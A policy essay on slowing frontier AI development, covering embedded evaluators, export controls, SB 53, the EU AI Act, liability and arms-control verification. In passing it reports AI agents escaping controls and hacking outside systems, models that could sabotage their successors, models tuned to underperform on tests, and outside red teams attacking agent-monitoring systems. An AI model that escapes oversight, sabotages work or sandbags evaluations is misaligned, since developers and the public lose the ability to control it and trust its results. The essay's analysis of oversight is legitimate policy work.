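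He describes how it works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an incentive to remember the successes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice to please Anthropic and so mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

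A race to the top differs from an ordinary race because, in principle, a company could set the standard for safety from second place. Amodei accepts that a company behind the leader can do this to some extent, but he says the leader can do it better. Anthropic therefore has a reason to seek the lead even if it cares only about spreading good practice. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and encouraging others to join both. He doesn't think this is worthwhile, because he considers Anthropic's own standards, the supposed top, far too low.

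Amodei also rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is a plain argument for racing. One of Anthropic's defenders on StanislavKrym's post applies the same reasoning to companies. He argues that if fast development has an 80% chance of going well at Anthropic and a 60% chance anywhere else, Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone. Amodei says the race to the top does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but this is an argument for doing that. Häggström rejects the whole calculation. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

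AI developers have a mixed record of copying each other's safety practices. Others wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and Amodei notes that the White House accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But most of the later frameworks were weak, and Anthropic later dropped its own promise to pause. Companies copy a practice more readily if it attracts staff and requires little sacrifice. A 90-day wait slows a company's research while its rivals continue, so others are unlikely to adopt it just because one company does.

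### Spending a lead

Using part of a lead for safety work is called spending the lead. A developer six months ahead of its rival could stop improving its models for three months, look for faults in them, and resume with a three-month lead. It could also run at half speed for six months, which uses up the same three months of lead but gives safety researchers twice as long. Neither choice requires trusting the rival, which would still be behind at the end even if it went at full speed.

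The plan fails if the leader has overestimated its lead. After a three-month stop, a leader that was really three months ahead is level with its rival, and one that was only a month ahead is two months behind. Hidden progress is more dangerous because the leader may not notice it. If the rival's best public model is six months behind but it also has an unreleased model only two months behind, the stop puts the rival a month ahead while its public models still appear to trail. The leader probably has unreleased models too, so comparing public models can either overstate or understate its lead.

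Recursive self-improvement could also erase the leader's lead during a stop. If the rival's AI doubles the rival's rate of progress, the rival makes six months of progress in three months, which eliminates a six-month lead even if the leader measured it correctly.

A cautious leader would therefore take short pauses and reassess its lead before each one. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that it is six months ahead, a 30% chance that it is four months ahead and a 20% chance that it is two months ahead. A three-month pause would then carry a 20% chance of falling behind, while a six-week pause would carry none, provided the rival didn't speed up. But reassessing helps only if the leader can learn something about the rival's unreleased work, through inspections or intelligence.

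Amodei says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. An American developer that slowed down alone for six months would therefore fall behind its domestic rivals. The American developers can use their lead over China for safety only if they all slow down, so a plan to do this has to include either an agreement between them or a law.

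Lifland would go further than Amodei. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he sees using that lead to slow down as a fallback. Amodei believes that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he says much less about needing China's agreement. Both men think China might race, and they disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take.

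### Widening the lead with export controls

The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and smaller training runs. If a shortage slowed a Chinese follower to 75% of the leader's pace, a six-month American lead would grow to nine months after a year. The Americans could then spend three months on safety and still be six months ahead.

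Smuggled and rented chips shrink this gain. If they brought the follower back to 90% of the leader's pace, the lead would grow by only 1.2 months in the year. Mowshowitz lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports. The version of the Chip Security bill that senators introduced in 2025 would have required exported chips to carry some means of checking their location.

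Opponents argue that the controls help China in the long run. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a Chinese chipmaker, which then has customers and money to improve its products. Nvidia loses the sales, and the United States loses the influence it gets when the world builds on American technology. This argument is stronger over ten years than over two, because new chip factories take years to build. If the dangerous period in AI is close, a shortage in 2027 matters more than a stronger Chinese industry in 2035. If AI progress is slow, the stronger industry matters more.

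Another objection is that Beijing will take the controls as a sign that Washington wants to hold China back, whatever Washington says about safety. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, which here is China's fear of an American victory. If controls increase the lead by half, from six months to nine, but also increase that fear by half, the leader may be no more careful than before. Nobody can put a number on enmity, but the model shows how controls might widen the lead without making anyone safer. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for a verified slowdown, although it would have less to offer if it had promised to keep them.

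Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to hold back Chinese developers too, because Chinese developers copy some American work. Export controls then matter most for slowing the progress they make on their own.

### Keeping options open

Some strategists would rather not commit the United States to any speed yet. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises in *Import AI 473* a RAND Corporation paper that recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy. RAND argues that nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, so the government should spend money now to keep its options open. It would invest in safety research, monitor AI development at home and abroad, build technology for verifying agreements, reform its security agencies and prepare plans for emergencies.

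RAND describes seven strategies that the country might pursue. They range from a verified worldwide moratorium, through joint development of superintelligence with China, to acceleration, which trusts markets to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful. One would have the United States stop its own frontier development and prevent or even destroy foreign programmes. The best choice depends on five uncertainties:

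| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for acceleration is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it is more attractive | Restrain AI or find other ways to protect civilisation |
| Can people cooperate to restrain AI? | Cooperative strategies are available | Restraint requires coercion |
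| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense for a country that can stay ahead | No single country can dictate terms |
| Can technology controls suppress a programme? | Deterrence is possible | Some can press ahead while others hold back |

The argument for full speed depends on the assumptions that cooperation will fail and that nothing can stop cheaters in time. RAND treats both as open questions and would fund work to answer them, such as developing verification methods before anyone has to sign an agreement.

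Leicht makes a more definite prediction. He expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China, because its speed will frighten them. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning new models. He wants the tools for slowing AI to be ready beforehand. Most of them, such as monitoring and testing, are also on RAND's list, though RAND would prepare the government to choose among strategies, of which slowing AI is only one.

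However, keeping options open favours continued development, because AI companies go on building stronger models while the government prepares. Some options also expire. A worldwide moratorium, for example, gets harder to enforce as more organisations learn to train dangerous models. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

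In a different RAND strategy, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose concentrating on avoiding a strategic disaster, such as a war that a rival starts with new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. They do not propose trying to win the race or restrict it. This approach needs little trust in anyone, but it does not give safety researchers more time.

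### Whose interests the rules would serve

David Sacks, the former AI czar, suspects Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Other sceptics see marketing. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere but argues that a slower pace would also suit the leading companies strategically.

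Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the employees' statement in July, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. He may well be right, but a sincere proposal can still favour the people who make it.

Karpf's objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is better because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. The September plan would have required rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already had. Karpf concludes that governments should write the rules without letting the industry shape them, and he doubts that evaluators can restrain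 a company unless the state backs them.

The November proposal, which came after Karpf's essay, meets some of this criticism. It would give the government power to block Anthropic's own training runs, and it would preserve lawsuits and stricter state laws. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would face no new burden until it got close. The effect of the waiting period would depend on who had to wait. The leader would keep its place if every company had to wait 60 days, but it would lose time to everyone behind it if the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as under Anthropic's own rule.

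Legislators can use Amodei's expertise without accepting his terms. They might start with the provisions that would burden Anthropic most, such as a 90-day wait instead of Anthropic's 14-day one, and ask companies behind the leaders what the draft leaves out.

### When slowing down together is illegal

American companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually treat a bare agreement to limit output as harshly as price-fixing. A safety motive may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models by 90 days could therefore expose both companies to prosecution and lawsuits. Even a public offer to wait if the other waits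 might look like an invitation to collude.

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sacks has told the companies to slow down if they want to, but refused them a legal exemption to coordinate. Each company can still slow down alone, but that is the choice a company afraid of its rivals is least willing to make. The law also discourages talks that might help rivals trust each other.

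People who distrust the companies have good reason to value antitrust law. A joint slowdown would also save the companies a great deal of money and could keep prices high, so they could easily present a cartel as a safety agreement. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring every frontier developer to wait equally long, because companies that obey a statute have not made a private agreement. The law already allows them to lobby together for such a statute. Congress could also exempt a narrow set of safety agreements, provided that officials approved each one and published its terms.

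### Why people who want speed might want pacing

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Leicht argues along these lines that techno-optimists should most fear a crackdown in which the government comes close to nationalising AI and decides who may build or use it. Politicians are most likely to do that after AI has advanced faster than everyone can cope with. Slower progress would give institutions and the people who defend computer networks time to adapt, so the industry might need fewer drastic rules. Someone could therefore oppose most safety regulation and still support a limit on the pace of AI development.

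Pacing can make sense even for someone who cares only about speed. If full speed carried a 30% chance of a disaster within a year that led the government to halt frontier development for two years, the expected loss would be 7.2 months of progress. If pacing delayed progress by two months but cut the chance of a halt to 10%, the total expected loss would be 4.4 months. With these invented figures, pacing is faster overall as long as it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about eight percentage points.

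An accelerationist can reply that the power to pace AI is dangerous, since a government that can order a 60-day wait can later order a longer one. Amodei's proposal would explicitly let an agency extend the wait. Whether to give it that power depends on whether a government is more likely to abuse a legal limit in calm times or to improvise a ban after a disaster. The June ban on two Anthropic models showed that the government can intervene even without a pacing law.

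## Safeguards on companies that do not rely on their word

A waiting period or a pause restrains a company only if outsiders can tell whether the company is complying. A developer could cheat in at least six ways, and each needs its own safeguard.

| How a developer could cheat | What would reveal or deter it | What it costs an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hide what a model can do | Examiners who run their own tests and may train the model further | Computing time, and one more group that could leak the model |
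| Skip tests or rush them | Time-stamped test records that examiners can compare with launch dates | Little, unless the tests themselves are slow |
| Use a model internally before anyone has checked it | Records of which models the company's researchers and agents are running | Slower research during the check |
| Publish only the flattering results | Examiners who see all the results and publish their own conclusions | Embarrassment, and some risk of helping rivals |
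| Silence staff | Legal protection and someone outside the company to report to | Time spent on complaints that turn out to be mistaken |
| Leave model weights poorly secured | Outside specialists who try to steal them | Expensive security that gets in researchers' way |

Hidden capabilities are hard to find because a model's test score depends partly on its harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A developer could therefore make a dangerous model look harmless by testing it with a poor harness, without falsifying any scores. It could also train the model to fail particular tests. Examiners can build their own harness and train the model further on the task, but they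 need far more access than a customer gets.

Outside examiners used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor long before either is released. Apollo Research is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument, but OpenAI's agents did break out during internal testing.

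Anthropic's public report in August is a recent example of selective reporting. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the report differed from the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

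METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. METR could point this out only because Anthropic had chosen to show it the private version too, which a company determined to hide the figure would not have done.

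Poor security undermines the other safeguards, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its protections and ignore any waiting period. One remedy is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit also keeps researchers from moving large files freely, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to raise it.

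### The White House accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

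Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of control that each company promised. The table shows who would check each layer, who would hear about a problem and what would happen next.

| Layer | Who checks | Who hears about it | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, including controls to stop them hacking | The company's own staff | The board committee | The company fixes the problem |
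| An internal team that makes sure the controls work | The company's own staff | The board committee | The team makes sure the company fixes it |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | An outsider that the company chooses | The board committee | The accord gives the auditor no power to act |
| An independent committee of the board | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | The committee makes sure the company fixes it |

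All the reports go to the board committee, and the accord does not require the committee to tell the government or the public anything. How well this works depends on the directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors who would have to overrule him on safety owe their seats to him.

The accord might still have helped before the July break-ins. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the staff who gave those warnings had reported to an independent committee, the executives could not have dismissed the warnings so easily. But the signatories had adopted several of the promised practices before they signed, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign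 voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI, for instance, already had a mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, and the model behind the break-in got past it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". A legally binding agreement would define a breach and let someone go to court over it. The accord has no deadline, no test of whether a control is "robust", no penalty and no rule about leaving. A company that hired a friendly auditor in 2029 could claim to have complied.

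Other laws partly fill this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had would risk legal action. Investors can sue over false statements in a share offering. These laws punish companies for lying about their safeguards but do not require them to have any.

Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Until then, the accord is useful mainly because journalists, investors and employees can ask each company who its auditor is and which directors read the auditor's reports.

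### How embedded evaluators work

Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. They can then compare what they see with what the company has promised.

Anthropic has made two such arrangements since Amodei promised them in September. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will look for weaknesses in Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started too. The six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and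 is in early talks with Hugging Face.

METR had deep access to Anthropic when it studied the speed of the company's research from 12 August to 29 October. According to Brinsa, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data from training and the date on which one unreleased model became available to most employees. An examiner would need that date to enforce a wait before internal use. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself or get the chance to.

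Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, meaning they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture is an odd choice by this standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet.

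METR is in a better position. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which it would have to buy or do without if the companies stopped providing it.

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories that the two set in advance, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic used this power heavily in November. METR can disclose that it removed something and whether its conclusions depended on what was removed.

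Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and it should matter to anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly. The arrangement does not include a regulator with a duty of secrecy, who could have read everything without helping a rival. There are no common standards yet for what evaluators may see or must report. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

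Outsiders have already found problems that companies had missed, even on short visits. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that a company uses to monitor its own AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, and found new vulnerabilities both times. Letting outsiders in also creates a security risk, because every evaluator with deep access is another target for spies. The same page reports two security incidents at METR this year, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive.

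### When examiners depend on the company

Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year and can see internal records. They also have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices.

Even examiners with these powers can fail. Washington Mutual, a savings bank, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the agency's budget. A Senate investigation later found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in about five years, but that the agency had not forced the bank to correct them. The agency was reluctant to confront one of its largest sources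 of income.

AI evaluators face a similar pressure even when the companies don't pay them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that any of the four could have left partway through without the public finding out. It also said that its need for good relations with the companies made it slower to object to redactions, and that it held back some unflattering remarks that were neither easy to defend nor important to its conclusions.

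*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges adds that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges was writing in September, before the METR team moved in. METR has since publicly questioned whether Anthropic had stayed below its own warning threshold, which is some evidence that METR will say unwelcome things, but it still has no legal right to stay.

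How examiners are chosen and paid affects how honestly they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

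The same changes would suit AI. If a company can choose among five evaluators, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one would pass it is 67%. A randomly assigned evaluator would have only a 20% chance of passing it. But few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of the best have worked at the companies or may want to. A government could require evaluators to wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they have examined, and could change which companies they examine every few years.

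### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some promises into legal duties. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

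Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, an escape generally counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not meet this condition. Lawyers could dispute whether the July break-ins qualify.

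The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September. It would pay for the AI agents used by OpenAI's median researcher for about 14 months at October's rate of use. The fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain several weeks on its rivals by breaking the law, though the publicity might.

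SB 53 also lets each company write most of the rules it must follow. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which it had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Precise promises make it easier for the state to prove a breach, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague.

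California's suit against OpenAI over its agents' escapes will be a better test of what a state can do. If the court orders safeguards, a company that defied the order would risk much more than $1 million.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

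Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it will. The Act also has a gap, because its duties for these models are tied to placing them on the European market. A developer may therefore be able to keep its strongest model in house and use it to build the next one, with very few duties under the Act.

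### Protecting people who report

Staff are most likely to know that a company is cheating, so a dishonest company would want to silence them. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and the company released former staff from the promises.

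California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but only if those employees work on assessing or managing critical risks. Other employees have only the state's general whistleblower protection, which covers reports of lawbreaking, and much reckless AI development is legal. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for internal reports. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

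Whistleblowers are most useful against schemes that involve many people. If 30 employees know that a company has faked its test records, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 79%, compared with 23% if only five know. Better protection that doubled each person's chance to 10% would raise these figures to 96% and 41%. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so everyone in a loyal workforce may stay silent.

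Employees also have a financial reason to stay silent. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of what it collects. SB 53 offers no such reward. Even if it did, 30% of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, far less than many AI researchers would lose by giving up their shares.

Protecting whistleblowers is among the least burdensome safeguards for an honest company. The company has to investigate some mistaken complaints and accept that an employee may take a secret to the attorney general, but it gets early warning of problems that managers would rather not pass on.

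### Why liability fails for the largest disasters

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so in principle it gives them a reason to take care without anyone inspecting them. It works best for ordinary accidents. If a model wrecks a customer's database, for example, the customer can sue and the developer can afford the damages.

Liability works much less well when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $1.4 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the world $14 trillion. The expected harm is $140 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $14 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money for the world, but not for the shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

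After the worst disasters, there might be no courts left to hear a lawsuit. Victims of smaller disasters would have to prove that a particular model caused the harm and that the developer had been careless, which is difficult if the developer holds all the records. Lawsuits also come years later, when the managers who took the risk may have sold their shares.

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, as the United States does with nuclear power stations. Insurers would want to inspect developers before covering them, and would charge careless ones more. But no insurer could pay $14 trillion, and the nuclear scheme limits what operators must pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has the money. Under such a rule, OpenAI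 might have had to pay heavily for the July break-ins, although they did little economic damage. Courts would first have to change how they award punitive damages.

### What would work against a dishonest company

A company that intends to deceive can still publish a safety framework, file a report on each model and appoint a board committee, because its managers write the documents and decide what the directors see. These safeguards mostly record the behaviour of companies that mean to comply, although prosecutors can bring charges over a false report if the truth comes out.

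Evaluators that a company admits voluntarily are only a little harder to deceive. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The evaluators now inside Anthropic see more, but a dishonest company could refuse their requests, redact their findings or end the arrangement.

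A dishonest company would have more trouble falsifying evidence that it does not control. If a company rents its computers, the cloud provider has its own record of when and how heavily the company used them, which an examiner can compare with the company's account of its training runs. Some of the largest providers have invested in the developers they serve, so examiners should have a legal right to these records rather than depend on the provider's goodwill. Employees protected from retaliation can also provide evidence, as can security specialists who test whether they can steal the model's weights.

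Evidence is of little use unless someone can act on it. Embedded evaluators would constrain a dishonest company if the law gave them a right of entry, a public body assigned and paid them, and a regulator read their unredacted findings and could block a model. A determined company could still run a secret experiment on a few computers, but hiding a large training run or months of internal use by hundreds of researchers would be much harder.

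The weaker safeguards are still useful for honest companies that race because they distrust each other. A developer willing to wait 90 days if its rivals do needs credible evidence that they are waiting. METR has access to the dates on which Anthropic's staff got new models. Such dates could provide that evidence if the other leading companies gave evaluators the same access and let them publish the dates.

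## Agreements between states that expect cheating

A government can make its own companies admit inspectors, but nobody can make the United States or China do so. Any limit on AI that covers both countries would have to work even though each expects the other to cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same expectation when they signed arms treaties, and the results varied greatly from treaty to treaty.

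### One treaty without inspections and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Americans had no right to visit the laboratory, so they could not prove their case. Western governments learned how large the programme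 was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Some of this cheating may have come from fear. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans had a secret programme too, though President Richard Nixon had ended it in 1969. Alibek changed his mind only in 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. Inspections in the 1970s might have reassured Soviet officials as well as exposing their cheating.

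The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where they were. The other side's inspectors could visit the declared sites at short notice to check the list, and could watch crews destroy the missiles. For 13 years, each side could also station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, the Americans could X-ray containers as they left, because a permitted missile looked much like a banned one. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

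Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. If the accusation was correct, the violation that ended the treaty happened after inspections had stopped.

The two treaties differed in more than inspections. A missile is large and has no civilian use, and finding a single banned one proves a breach, whereas a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory. The INF Treaty also suited Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending. AI has something in common with both technologies, because training the strongest models takes enormous buildings that also serve ordinary customers.

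### What inspectors might learn

Inspectors have to see enough to catch a cheat without seeing so much that they help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the difficulty of doing both is the main obstacle to arms control. They find evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of all arming by states in the past two centuries.

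Iraq had reason to worry about what inspectors learned. American officials told *The New York Times* in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspections as cover for spying on Iraq. Democracies worry about this too. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would put commercial and defence secrets at risk and still miss cheats.

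In the race game, each side gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, so an agreement that both keep raises each side's payoff by 2. If losing secrets to inspectors would lower a state's payoff by more than 2, it should refuse to sign even if it is certain that its rival would comply.

The security risks of inspection could be high for AI. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might copy a valuable training method, or learn which building to attack in a war. AI has two features that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies as making a technology particularly hard to control. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors need to look closely. It is also used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, so a close look exposes more secrets.

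One of the RAND strategies that Clark summarises is a joint project in which the United States leads a group of countries, including China, that pools its computing power and develops superintelligence under shared governance. The partners wouldn't need to spy on a data centre they ran together, but each would still have to check that the others had not built a separate one.

### How good inspections have to be

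Inspections can be useful even if they miss some cheating. In the original race game, a state that races alone gets 3 and one that holds back alone gets 0, so state A holds back only if it is more than 67% sure that state B will too. Let p be the chance that B holds back, and d the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time for the other side to respond. If they catch one, both states race and each gets 2.

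1. If A holds back, it gets 4 when B does too. If B cheats, A gets 2 when inspectors catch B in time and 0 when they don't, an average of 2d. A can therefore expect 4p + 2d(1 − p).
2. If A cheats while B holds back, it gets 2 if inspectors catch it and 3 if they don't, an average of 3 − d. If both cheat, A gets 2. A can therefore expect p(3 − d) + 2(1 − p).
3. Holding back is better if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to p > 2(1 − d)/(3 − d).

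With no inspections, d is 0 and the threshold is 2/3, as before. With d = 0.8, it is 0.4/2.2, or about 18%.

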